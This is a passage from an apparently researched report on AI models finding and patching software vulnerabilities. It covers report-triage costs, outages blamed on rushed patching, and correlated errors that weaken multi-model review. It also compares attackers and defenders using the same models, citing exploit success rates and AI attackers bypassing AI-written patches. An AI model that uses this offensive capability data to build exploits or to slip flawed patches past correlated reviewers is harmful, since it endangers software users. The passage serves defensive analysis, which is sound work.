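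Monperrus acknowledges that a model family that both writes and reviews code may have the same blind spots in both roles. The essay proposes using several agents, potentially based on different models, that say when they are unsure, and merging a change only if they all approve. This rule should catch more bad patches, because any one agent can block a change, but it would also delay more good patches, and someone would have to settle the disputes. The way a change is described can also bias model reviewers, so their agreement is weaker evidence if they all read the same description.

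The dispute matters less for serious vulnerabilities than the essay's title suggests. Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new kinds of system design, and regulated code for which a named person is legally responsible. A patch for a critical flaw in widely used software would usually count as high-risk, so a person would still approve it.

### How much checking costs

Someone has to read each vulnerability report before deciding what to do about it, and the cost depends heavily on how many of the reports are real:

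```
time per real flaw = time per report ÷ share of reports that are real
```

Maintainers of ImageMagick, an image-processing program, estimate that they need 30 to 60 minutes to read and understand a security report before starting on a fix. If each report takes 45 minutes, they spend 7.5 hours to find one real flaw when one report in ten is real, but only 50 minutes when nine in ten are. Filtering the reports first can save the maintainers most of that time.

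The ImageMagick estimate comes from Codename MDASH, a pilot by Microsoft and GitHub, the code-hosting site that Microsoft owns. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) reports that the pilot reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects.

The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026) describes a trial in which Microsoft's MAI Cyber model scanned open-source code and GitHub's security team removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed by hand that each problem was real and worked out a fix, spending an average of about two days per project. The maintainers received a report only after these steps.

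By November 15, the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of the fixes had appeared in a release. The other 41 were in the projects' code but had not reached people who install only released versions.

At 30 to 60 minutes each, the 99 reports take 50 to 99 hours to read across six projects, while every thousand raw findings would have taken 500 to 1,000 hours. The pilot doesn't show how much the suggested fixes sped up repairs, because it had no comparison group that received reports without them. It also used Microsoft's money and staff, which most projects don't have.

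Even with good reports, repairs lag behind discovery. A maintainer of Netty, a networking library in the pilot, told the organizers that the hard part is no longer finding vulnerabilities but fixing them, which depends on the maintainers' limited time. Other programs have backlogs too:

| Program | Flaws reported | Fixes made |
|---|---|---|
| Codename MDASH, six projects | 99 | 55 (56%) |
| Codename MDASH, Linux kernel | 59 | 38 (64%) |
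| Trail of Bits, 70 codebases | 2,036 | 466 (23%) |
| Project Glasswing, open-source projects | 530 | 75 (14%) |

The Linux figures come from *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026), by the same Microsoft laboratory. The researchers built working exploits for eight of the kernel flaws to show that a user of the machine could take full control of it. A working exploit is strong proof that a flaw matters, but building one adds to the work behind each report.

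Trail of Bits counts potential bugs, including reports closed during the first check, so its 23% understates the share of real flaws with a merged fix. Another 213 of its reports had a proposed fix waiting for the project's approval. The Project Glasswing figure dates from May, when many of the reports were only weeks old. The percentages therefore aren't comparable across the four programs, but in each one a large share of the reported flaws had no finished fix when the figures were published.

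The number of vulnerability reports is still growing. More projects on GitHub are opening private channels for these reports, and researchers are using the channels at a record rate, according to *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub* (Evans, 2026). GitHub also had to restructure its own bug bounty program, which pays outsiders who report flaws in its products, after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). The company now runs one public program and one private one.

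AI-written patches could shorten the repair queue, but each one needs review. A maintainer who receives a report with a wrong patch has to understand the flaw, work out why the patch fails and then write another. That can take longer than starting from the report alone. The pilot avoided this problem by having people check each report and prepare its fix, so its results are better evidence for human checking than for unreviewed AI patches.

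### What haste can cost

A defender who skips the checks saves time but risks breaking a working system. In November 2026, a series of failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the problems appeared to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions. They drew only an indirect connection to AI, writing that as AI tools uncover more vulnerabilities, organizations race to patch them, and the rush can cause failures. The US government said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them.

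The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) cites experts who consider emergency patching a major cause of some recent outages and warn that rushed patches can fail because they change core systems. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, also said that companies' patching was causing short-term disruption. The volume of patches makes this plausible. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier.

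If each patch had even a small chance of causing a failure, a twentyfold increase in patches would cause many more failures even if their quality stayed the same. If one patch in 1,000 breaks something important, an organization that installs 60 patches a month can expect such a failure about once every 17 months. With 1,200 patches a month, it can expect more than one a month. The one-in-1,000 rate is only illustrative, and real updates combine many fixes, but this is why a testing routine that was good enough in 2025 may no longer be.

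Neither news report says that a model wrote any of the patches, so the outages are evidence about the danger of installing changes quickly, whoever wrote them. Waiting is risky too, so a staged rollout is a reasonable compromise for an organization that can't review every patch closely. It would catch many failures of this kind within hours, but it wouldn't catch a patch that leaves the vulnerability open, so expert reviewers' limited time is better spent checking whether patches fix the vulnerability.

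## Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

Different AI models fail on the same cases much more often than they would if their failures were independent. On PatchBench, all 11 agents failed on the same 67 of 213 vulnerabilities, although independent failures would probably have left none unsolved. It is less clear how much of this overlap comes from shared blind spots rather than from cases that are hard for every model. Security researchers have published few direct measurements.

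### How correlation weakens a second check

Suppose two checkers each miss a share *p* of the flaws they review, and *r* is the correlation between their misses. If *r* is 0, the misses are independent. If *r* is 1, both checkers miss exactly the same flaws. The share that both miss is:

```
both miss = p² + r × p × (1 − p)
```

If each checker misses 20% of flaws, the formula gives these results:

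| Correlation | Flaws both miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 8.8% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

When two checkers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, three times as many flaws get past both as when the correlation is 0. A team that assumes the misses are independent will therefore overestimate how much a second model adds. The counts from Song's experiment with planted errors imply a correlation of about 0.3 between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The two models' findings overlapped less than those of two reviews by the same model.

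### Separately written programs that fail together

Software engineers studied this problem long before language models. In 1978, Chen and Avizienis proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification. A computer runs every version on each input and takes the majority answer. The method assumes that the versions rarely fail on the same input.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile, without communicating with one another. On a million random inputs, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

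Eckhardt and Lee had already explained how this can happen without any contact between programmers. Some inputs are harder than others, and everyone is more likely to get the hard ones wrong. Let *d* be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input, and *p* the average of *d* over all inputs. Two separately written programs then fail together at this rate:

```
both fail = average of d² = p² + variance of d
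```

Suppose 80% of inputs are easy and 20% are hard, and each program fails on 5% of the easy inputs and 80% of the hard ones. Each program then fails on 20% of inputs overall, and two programs fail together on 13%, compared with 4% if their failures were independent. That is a correlation of about 0.56, even though neither programmer picked up a mistake from the other.

Littlewood and Miller extended the analysis to programs developed by different methods. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for another, two programs developed by those methods can fail together even less often than if their failures were independent. This is a reason to combine a model's review with a fuzzer or a solver, since each may miss different flaws.

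In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the missile experiment with AI. They combined five coding systems with 23 models and asked for versions in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 screening tests. On a million random inputs, 27 of these programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent.

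Most of the faulty programs made the same geometry mistake. Part of the specification requires checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. When the points lie almost in a line, that circle is far larger than the smallest one that could contain them. Using a different coding system gave little protection against such mistakes. Of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different systems, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

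Voting still helped. When Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs, the average fell from 387 failures per million inputs to 131. However, one very bad program accounted for more than half of the failures by single programs, and two better programs can usually outvote it. Voting helped less when programs shared mistakes, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test with 12 models and 224 programming-contest problems. They discarded programs that failed basic tests and compared the errors of the rest in pairs. On typical inputs, about 66% of the pairs had errors that overlapped significantly more than chance would predict. On extreme inputs, such as the largest size allowed, the share was 72%.

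Majority votes among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%. That was 44% of the gain that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was only 24%. Mixing models helped more than mixing programming languages. Rewording the prompt made little difference, even when the new prompt asked for an unconventional solution.

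No combination beat the best single model. The strongest pair, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached 97%, while GPT-OSS reached 98% on its own. A team planning to use a panel of models should therefore compare the panel with its best member rather than its average member.

Counting failed tests can also make programs look more different than they are. For one problem, Nogueira and colleagues found 16 patterns of failure among 34 partly correct programs, but most of the programs failed for the same underlying reason. Contest problems are short and precisely specified, so these results don't show how strongly models' errors correlate on real security work. The experiment also left out the largest models.

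### Do models give the same wrong answers?

The largest study of shared errors, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), uses multiple-choice results from two public collections, Helm and a Hugging Face leaderboard. For each pair of models, it takes the questions both got wrong and counts how often they chose the same wrong answer.

| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
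| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer when both erred | 60% | 42% |
| Expected from random wrong answers | 33% | 13% |
| Increase if the models share a developer | 2.2 points | 6.6 points |
| Increase if both models are well above average in accuracy | 13.5 points | 5.0 points |

The last two rows come from the study's statistical model, which estimates each factor's effect while holding the others fixed. "Well above average" means one standard deviation above the average. On Helm, accuracy mattered much more than the developer, so a defender who replaces one strong model with a strong model from another company may gain less variety than expected.

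Shared errors also distort grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, this inflated the scores of models less accurate than the grader, especially those from the same developer, because shared wrong answers counted as correct.

The link between accuracy and shared errors may not hold for code. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures. This is compatible with the multiple-choice result because the two studies measured different things. The programming study measured whether two programs fail the same test. The multiple-choice study looked only at questions that both models got wrong, and measured whether they chose the same answer. Two models might rarely fail on the same question but give the same wrong answer whenever they do.

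Larger panels don't remove the problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how much independent information a panel of nine model judges provides and found that it was worth about 2.2 independent votes. The panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member. A standard approximation shows why adding judges soon stops helping:

```
effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)
```

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, this gives 2.2 effective votes. Even an unlimited number of judges would give only about 2.6 effective votes (1 ÷ 0.39).

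*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. Each model estimated the probability of "yes", and its error was that estimate minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini.

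Some of the outcomes could have been in the models' training data, so Spiro removed 154 questions that all three models had answered correctly with extreme confidence. The average correlation barely changed, from 0.77 to 0.78. Spiro describes the models as a single oracle with noise and says that correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3.

That conclusion is too strong, because the way the study measures error produces some of the correlation. Each model's error is its forecast minus the same outcome, so a surprising event moves both errors in the same direction. If two forecasters answered 50% to every question, their errors would be perfectly correlated, even though they shared only a lack of information. The models' common tendency to overestimate the probability of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, is better evidence of shared bias. The models are also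 old by current standards.

### Shared blind spots or hard questions?

Any claim that models agree too much needs a baseline for how much they should agree. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows that the choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. "Monoculture" here means many people relying on models that behave similarly. The criticism comes partly from one of the multiple-choice study's own researchers, Nikhil Garg.

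A simple baseline uses only each model's accuracy. It treats every question as equally hard, so it counts agreement on very easy and very hard questions as evidence of similarity. The researchers added question difficulty with a formula that psychologists use for exams:

```
chance of a correct answer = Φ(a × ability + d)
```

*d* is higher for easier questions, and *a* measures how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones. The function Φ converts the result into a probability. The researchers then measured how much agreement remained after the formula had accounted for ability and difficulty.

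With this baseline, the excess agreement on Helm and Hugging Face shrank greatly. For some pairs it changed from strongly positive to slightly negative, meaning they agreed less than expected.

This doesn't prove that the models are independent, because the formula estimates each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model shares a blind spot, the questions it affects just look hard. When Jo and colleagues analyzed only OpenAI models, the correlation between them almost disappeared. It returned as the researchers added models from other developers, which got different questions wrong. Shared errors are therefore hardest to detect when all the models are alike.

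The researchers also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. They recommend deciding in advance what the baseline should account for, using a varied set of models, and checking whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable baselines. For Hugging Face, they found that models fell into groups that matched their origins better than their skills, and concluded that some monoculture exists, but they could not decide whether it does for Helm.

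A defender doesn't need to settle this dispute to know how many flaws will get past both models, since the joint miss rate is the same whatever causes it. The cause does matter for deciding what to do next, because running the same model again helps with some failures but not others.

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, mathematically analyze two sources of error in simple yes-or-no classifiers. Some errors come from randomness in the training method, so training again on the same data can produce a model that gets the case right. Other errors come from the data. If the data contain no example of a rare case, every model trained on them may fail in the same way, and only more data will help.

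Suppose one kind of flaw makes up 1 in 1,000 training examples. A random set of 1,000 examples has a 37% chance of containing none, while a set of 5,000 has about a 0.7% chance. Language models are far more complex than these classifiers, but many of them learn from the same public code. If that code rarely contains a certain kind of flaw, a model from another company may be no better at finding it.

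### The 67 tasks that no agent solved

PatchBench provides a way to apply these ideas to security patches. Shen and colleagues report how often each of their 11 agents failed, but they don't calculate how often all 11 would fail together by chance. The calculation here is not theirs. It multiplies the failure rates from their published results:

```
0.408 × 0.418 × 0.432 × 0.516 × 0.521 × 0.559
      × 0.573 × 0.577 × 0.620 × 0.685 × 0.704 ≈ 0.0011
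```

If the agents had failed independently, all of them would have failed on about 0.1% of the 213 tasks, or less than one task. In fact, they all failed on 67 tasks, or 31%.

Shared underlying models explain part of the gap. The 11 agents use only six models from three developers, and five of the agents run GPT-5.6 Sol, one of them together with Claude Opus 4.8. A fairer comparison takes the best agent built only on each developer's models:

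| Agents | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| All 11 | 0.1% (less than one task) | 31% (67 tasks) |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, and OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10% (about 21 tasks) | At least 31% (67 tasks) |

The second row is a minimum because these three agents may also have failed together on tasks that a different agent solved. Even with one agent per developer, the agents failed together at least three times as often as they would have if their failures were independent.

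Task difficulty could explain all of the remaining gap. If 67 tasks were beyond every agent and the agents failed independently on the other 146, the expected result would be almost exactly what Shen and colleagues observed. PatchBench also selects flaws whose cause lies away from the crash, so many of its tasks are likely to be hard for the same reason.

The 67 tasks can be solved, because each has a reference patch, but the people who made those patches may have had knowledge or time that the agents lacked. Faulty checks could also cause joint failures by rejecting good patches from every agent. They probably explain few of the failures, since the rejected Codex patches that the researchers reviewed for such errors were all faulty. However, the researchers did not report a similar review of all 67 tasks.

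Running more agents would have helped only modestly. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 87 tasks, and the other ten agents together solved 20 of these. A team that ran all 11 and always picked a correct patch when one existed would have raised its success rate from 59% to 69%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the team would have to recognize the correct patch.

### What security tests have measured

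Other patching results also suggest that models succeed and fail on the same flaws. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) tested 14 models on 15 real flaws and 41 artificial ones. Only two flaws, one real and one artificial, were fixed by exactly one model.

For the real flaws, that is weak evidence of correlation. With 14 models, a flaw that one model can fix is often one that another can fix too, even if their successes are independent. The artificial flaws are more informative because most models fixed only about one to four of them. At such low rates, independent successes would have left roughly 15 flaws that exactly one model fixed, but there was only one. Difficulty could again be the reason, and many of the models are small or old.

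*QuiLL* (2025) found a similar pattern in vulnerability detection. It counted a detection as fully correct only if the model's reasoning was also right. The models largely succeeded on the same known vulnerabilities, with the weaker ones succeeding on a smaller subset. For several vulnerabilities, no model reasoned correctly. Adding a weak model as a second reviewer helps little when it succeeds mostly where a strong model also does.

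*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports "universal blind spots", samples on which every tested model failed. In one case, the models confused weak encryption with passwords or keys written directly into the code. The models also all raised false alarms on some of the same harmless samples.

The paper's figures suggest that false alarms shared by every model are uncommon. On one test with 72 harmless samples, the model with the fewest false alarms raised 7, so at most 7 of those samples can have misled every model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed only 6 of the test's 78 vulnerable samples, but it also raised 31 false alarms.

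Some flaws are easy for nearly every model. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) tested models on four plugins for WordPress, a program for running websites. Every model found the same flaw at least once. It exposed files outside the intended folder. Detection rates depended on the plugin as well as the model, as expected from Eckhardt and Lee's account of difficulty. Most models' rates also changed between repeated runs, so some misses were due to chance, and another run could catch those flaws.

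Models can overlap to different degrees in their false alarms and their missed attacks. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) gave five models records of computer activity and asked them to identify signs of an attack. Usually, no more than two models raised the same false alarm. In one set of results, the models raised 37 distinct false alarms, and only one of these was shared, by two models.

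A defender could therefore remove many false alarms by requiring two models to agree, but would also miss more attacks, because an attack that only one model flags would no longer raise an alert. The study could not easily compare missed attacks, since a model that labels everything harmless leaves little to analyze. The overlap in missed attacks matters more for safety, and it could be high even though the overlap in false alarms is low.

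A team can measure the overlap itself by giving two models flaws it has already fixed and counting the ones both miss. The first formula, rearranged, then gives the correlation:

```
r = (share both miss − p²) ÷ (p × (1 − p))
```

If each model misses 20 of 100 flaws and both miss the same 12, the correlation between their misses is (0.12 − 0.04) ÷ 0.16, or 0.5. A sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate, because a joint miss rate anywhere from about 7% to 20% could plausibly produce 12 shared misses. Past flaws may also be easier than new ones if the models saw the fixes in training.

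## Does it help or hurt defenders when attackers use the same models?

Sharing a model with attackers can help or hurt defenders. Defenders benefit if they run the attacker's model on their own code first, because they can then fix the flaws the attacker would have found with it. They lose that benefit if the attacker searches longer, uses a different model or knows more about the software. No published experiment appears to have compared attackers who use the defender's model family with attackers who use another, so the evidence is indirect.

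### Two kinds of similarity

Defenders are worse off when the checker of a defense is similar to its author, because both may miss the same flaw. For example, if both overlook the library's import tool, the checker approves the faulty patch.

Defenders can benefit when an attacker searches for flaws in a similar way to them. Suppose an attacker uses the author's model to look for flaws in the library's code. If the model overlooks the import tool again, the attacker misses the hole too. If it notices the import tool, the library could have found the hole first by running the same search.

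*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns against letting one kind of model write, defend and test software, because it would fail in the same places in all three roles. The same reasoning is mildly reassuring when a real attacker uses that kind of model, since it would miss the same flaws the defender's model missed.

A model's blind spots can differ between roles, though. In Blain and Noiseux's experiment, models recognized most of their own flawed programs as flawed. An attacker can therefore use a model to find mistakes that the same model made when writing code.

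### How much searching matters

Suppose a model finds a certain flaw in 5% of runs. The defender makes *D* runs and patches whatever they reveal, and then the attacker makes *A* runs with the same model:

```
chance that only the attacker finds the flaw = 0.95^D × (1 − 0.95^A)
```

| Defender's runs | Attacker's runs | Defender misses it | Attacker's runs would find it | Only the attacker finds it |
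|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 36% | 99% | 36% |
| 20 | 20 | 36% | 64% | 23% |
| 100 | 100 | 0.6% | 99% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 20 | 0.6% | 64% | 0.4% |

These numbers are illustrative and assume that runs are independent. In this example, the defender's own effort matters most. Once the defender has made 100 runs, the attacker gains little by going from 20 runs to 100.

Even a 0.4% chance matters, because an attacker may need only one flaw. If a program has 200 flaws like this one, the chance that the attacker alone finds at least one is about 53%.

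When the attacker uses a different model, more runs may not help the defender. If the defender's model never finds a flaw that the attacker's model finds in 5% of runs, an attacker with 20 runs has a 64% chance of finding it.

### Are repeated runs independent?

Real runs are less random than the example assumes. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) had five configurations of Claude models scan ten small JavaScript projects five times each, then compared the results with those of Snyk Code, a conventional code scanner that their employer sells. Of the 158 model findings that Snyk Code also reported, 134 appeared in all five runs, while 80 of the 161 other findings appeared only once.

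Some misses were just as consistent. In all five runs on the largest project, Claude Opus 4.6 at high effort missed every listed flaw that let users reach files outside the permitted folder. Running a model again makes little difference for flaws it nearly always finds or nearly always misses, but it matters for flaws it finds only some of the time, like the one in the example.

Snyk's list is incomplete, and the company has an interest in showing that customers still need its scanner. All 25 model runs reported the same database flaw, probably a real one, that Snyk Code had missed. But all 25 also reported a database flaw in a function that only printed its input, so a finding that recurs can still be false.

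### How often do separate AI systems find the same flaw?

The best measurement of how often different models find the same flaws comes from Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*. They ran 24 models twice each on a program that passes requests to language models. Its flaws were not public at the time, so the models couldn't have memorized them. Of the 265 security flaws confirmed on review, 227 (86%) were each found by at least two models, and the other 38 were each found by only one.

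The best model, GLM-5.3, found 160 of the 265 flaws (60%) in its two runs. A defender who relied on it alone would have missed 105 flaws that attackers could find with other models. The total excludes flaws that every model missed, and the study covers only one program.

A rough test using the published totals shows that some flaws are much easier for GLM-5.3 to find than others. The model found an average of 121 of the 265 flaws per run, or 46%. If each flaw had been equally easy to find, the second run would have found about 46% of the flaws from the first, but it found about 68%.

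Maintainers see the same overlap in the bug reports they receive. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* tells people to treat any bug they found with AI as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, "often on the same day". Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* quotes the kernel's creator complaining in May 2026 about "different people finding the same things with the same tools". A month earlier, in a comment that Willison (2026) republished, the developer Willy Tarreau said that duplicates now arrived daily, which had never happened before, and that the people sending them might be using slightly different tools.

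The only rough rate of duplicate reports comes from Douglas Bagnall, who works on the file-sharing software Samba. Bagnall (2026) told a security mailing list that Samba receives more than one report for maybe a third of its valid security bugs. The invalid reports so far were each wrong in a different way, which fits the many one-off findings in Snyk's test.

Not everyone agrees that duplicates are common. In a discussion archived by Openwall (2026), one participant had sent about a dozen reports to a major project and heard of no duplicates. Another replied that many projects now throw out AI-written reports without telling the sender.

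These accounts cover people who report flaws, which attackers don't do, and they rarely name the models involved. An attacker may also know about a bug that only one person reports, so a third is a poor estimate of how often attackers find the same flaws as defenders. But the accounts show that a defender who finds a flaw with a common model has little reason to expect it to stay secret. When both sides find the same flaws, defenders can find the ones attackers would use, but they have less time to patch them.

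### What an attacker can add

A skilled user can find many more flaws with the same model. Galea Curmi and Wilde gave the open model GLM-5.1 a minimal prompt and then one that described the task, the types of vulnerability and common false alarms. The average number of confirmed flaws rose from 30.5 to 71.5 per run. For GPT-5.5, it rose only from 80 to 86.5. A defender who runs an open model with a simple prompt may therefore miss much of what a skilled attacker would find with the same model.

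Attackers can also keep findings that defenders throw away. Each model in the study reviewed its own reports to reduce false alarms, and discarded about a tenth of the real problems it had found, counting both ordinary bugs and security flaws. An attacker who can test each report against a copy of the software has less need for this review.

Price affects how long each side can search. In the same study, a run with GPT-5.5 cost about $108. A run with the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna cost about $12 and found more confirmed flaws on average. Getting about nine Luna runs for the price of one GPT-5.5 run would help either side, but an attacker can use them all on one target, while a defender has to cover everything it owns.

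An attacker may also study the defender's model in advance. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) found that each model tends to repeat its own weaknesses, even in programs for different purposes. An attacker who knows which model wrote a defense could therefore know which kinds of mistake to expect.

### Can cheaper models find what Claude Mythos finds?

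Soon after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the security company AISLE disputed the idea that only restricted models can find serious flaws. If that idea were true, defenders with access to those models would have a safe lead. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave smaller models the code containing two flaws that Anthropic had showcased. All eight models recognized the flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, but only one fully explained a subtler flaw in another system, OpenBSD.

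Fort had already isolated the relevant code, which is a large part of the work. Two other tests gave models whole files, and the results for the FreeBSD flaw were less even:

| Study | What the models received | Result on the FreeBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Fort | The faulty function and some background | 8 of 8 models found it |
| Semgrep | The whole file | Claude Opus 4.6 named the right function in 7 of 8 runs, GPT-5.4 in 2 of 8 |
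| David and Gervais | Both affected files | GPT-5.5 found it in 3 of 3 attempts, Claude Opus in 1 of 3, Kimi K2 in 0 of 3 |

In *Needles and haystacks*, a test by Semgrep, another code-scanning company, Opus 4.6 named a wrong function before it found the right one. All three leading models in the test recognized the flaw when they were given only the function that contained it.

David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, tested models on six flaws linked to Mythos. GPT-5.5 found the intended flaw in 5 of 18 attempts, Claude in 1 and Kimi K2 in none. The models often picked a different suspicious passage in the file. The paper calls its Claude model Opus 4.7, but the identifier in its methods section belongs to Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, so the result is little evidence of how Opus 4.7 would perform.

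A model that can recognize a flaw may still fail to recognize that it has been fixed. After a reader's challenge, Fort gave six of the models the patched FreeBSD function three times each. Only one correctly accepted it every time, and three reported a vulnerability every time. AISLE sells a system that combines models with its own search and checking tools, so it has a stake in the claim that such systems matter more than the model. But it published the failures on patched code, which makes the rest of its account more credible.

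The gap was much wider for exploits. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, Anthropic gave its models known crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview built a working exploit in 181 of 250 trials, and Opus 4.6 did so in 2. The test left out the browser's outer layers of protection, so it doesn't measure attacks on a complete browser.

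Both sides are therefore partly right. Cheaper models could recognize some of the same flaws once another tool had narrowed the search, but they were far worse at turning flaws into attacks. The gap in finding flaws has since shrunk. SecurityWeek reported in July that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 found vulnerabilities at nearly the rate of the restricted Mythos 5 in the company's own test, but was still well behind on exploits. In Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), a November test of finding and patching bugs, the leading model scored 80.4% at $3.66 per task, and MiMo V2.6 Flash scored 75.4% at $0.05.

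### The same agents as attackers and defenders

Finding a flaw first helps defenders only if they can also repair it. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on finding and repairing flaws, using 25 real systems and 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. An agent had up to three attempts to detect an unknown flaw, exploit one described in a report, or patch one.

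| Agent | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with o3 | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| Codex with o4-mini | 5.0% | 32.5% | 90.0% |
| Claude Code | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Custom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |
| Custom agent with GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 55.0% | 50.0% |

The coding products were better at patching than at exploiting, while the two custom agents were slightly better at exploiting. Detection was by far the weakest skill, and a defender's head start depends on it. The published results cover models from 2025, so the low detection rates are out of date.

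*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026), a newer comparison, often favors attackers. It tested three agents on 209 publicly known memory flaws. An attack succeeded if it triggered the flaw, and a repair succeeded if the program still built and the trigger no longer worked.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode with GPT-5.5 | 201 (96%) | 178 (85%) |
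| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 (80%) | 120 (57%) |
| OpenCode with GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 (77%) | 175 (84%) |

The repair test is lenient, so the share of correct patches is probably lower than the repair score. On five other sets of tasks, whose solutions were not public, repair scores were higher than attack scores in two sets and lower in three. Neither study supports a general claim that AI favors attackers or defenders.

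Heldt and colleagues also came closest to testing a shared model. In repeated rounds, GPT-5.6 Sol played both attacker and defender, and the attacker could read the defender's patch. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code, but a patch that failed to build or broke the program also counted as a win for the attacker. The researchers examined only five rounds in detail, so the number of patches the attacker actually bypassed is unknown.

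In 92 of 524 periods after the defender had stopped the first exploit, at least one other exploit still worked. Some of those periods fell mid-repair, so the share could be lower for finished patches. Still, an attacker using the same model as the defender could get past the defender's fixes.

Older contests used weaker models. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes 23 matches in which Claude Sonnet 4 ran both teams, and most often neither team broke into the other's system. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), different models played each other. We can't tell from either paper whether sharing a model family with the attacker helps the defender, because that requires running the same defender on the same tasks against attackers from its own family and from other families.

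### The software monoculture debate

The worry about everyone relying on one model resembles an older one about operating systems. In 2003, the security specialist Dan Geer and six colleagues argued in *CyberInsecurity* that Microsoft's dominance was itself a danger. If nearly all computers run Windows, one flaw can expose nearly all of them, and a self-spreading program can reach them before anyone reacts.

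Critics, including the security specialist Marcus Ranum, thought the danger was overstated. An organization with several operating systems needs more expertise and has more kinds of software to patch, and an intruder may need a flaw in only one of them. Bruce Schneier, one of the seven authors, later accepted part of the criticism. Computers with the same operating system still differ in their settings and protections, so a single attack rarely works against all of them.

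A shared model is less dangerous than a shared operating system in one respect. Two copies of Windows can contain the same flaw, but two patches by the same model are for different programs, so an attacker who defeats one still has work to do on the other. Recovery could be harder, however, because improving a model doesn't fix the patches it has already written, whereas Microsoft can send one update to every copy of Windows.

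Buying from several developers may also add less variety than it seems to. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that weaknesses can pass from a large model to smaller ones through distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. The paper covers inputs that make models misbehave, so it doesn't show that the models miss the same flaws in code.

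### Early access for defenders

Programs such as Project Glasswing and Daybreak try to let defenders search for flaws with these models before attackers do. In the example with a 5% chance per run, 100 early runs would miss a flaw only 0.6% of the time. The benefit depends on patching, though, because an attacker with a similar model can still find and exploit a flaw that the defender knows about but hasn't fixed. Most of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects by May were still unpatched.

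Defenders' head start can be short. Opus 5 was nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws and cost less, and using a cheaper model from another company may not require Anthropic's permission. Defenders also have to keep searching because new code is added after the early scan.

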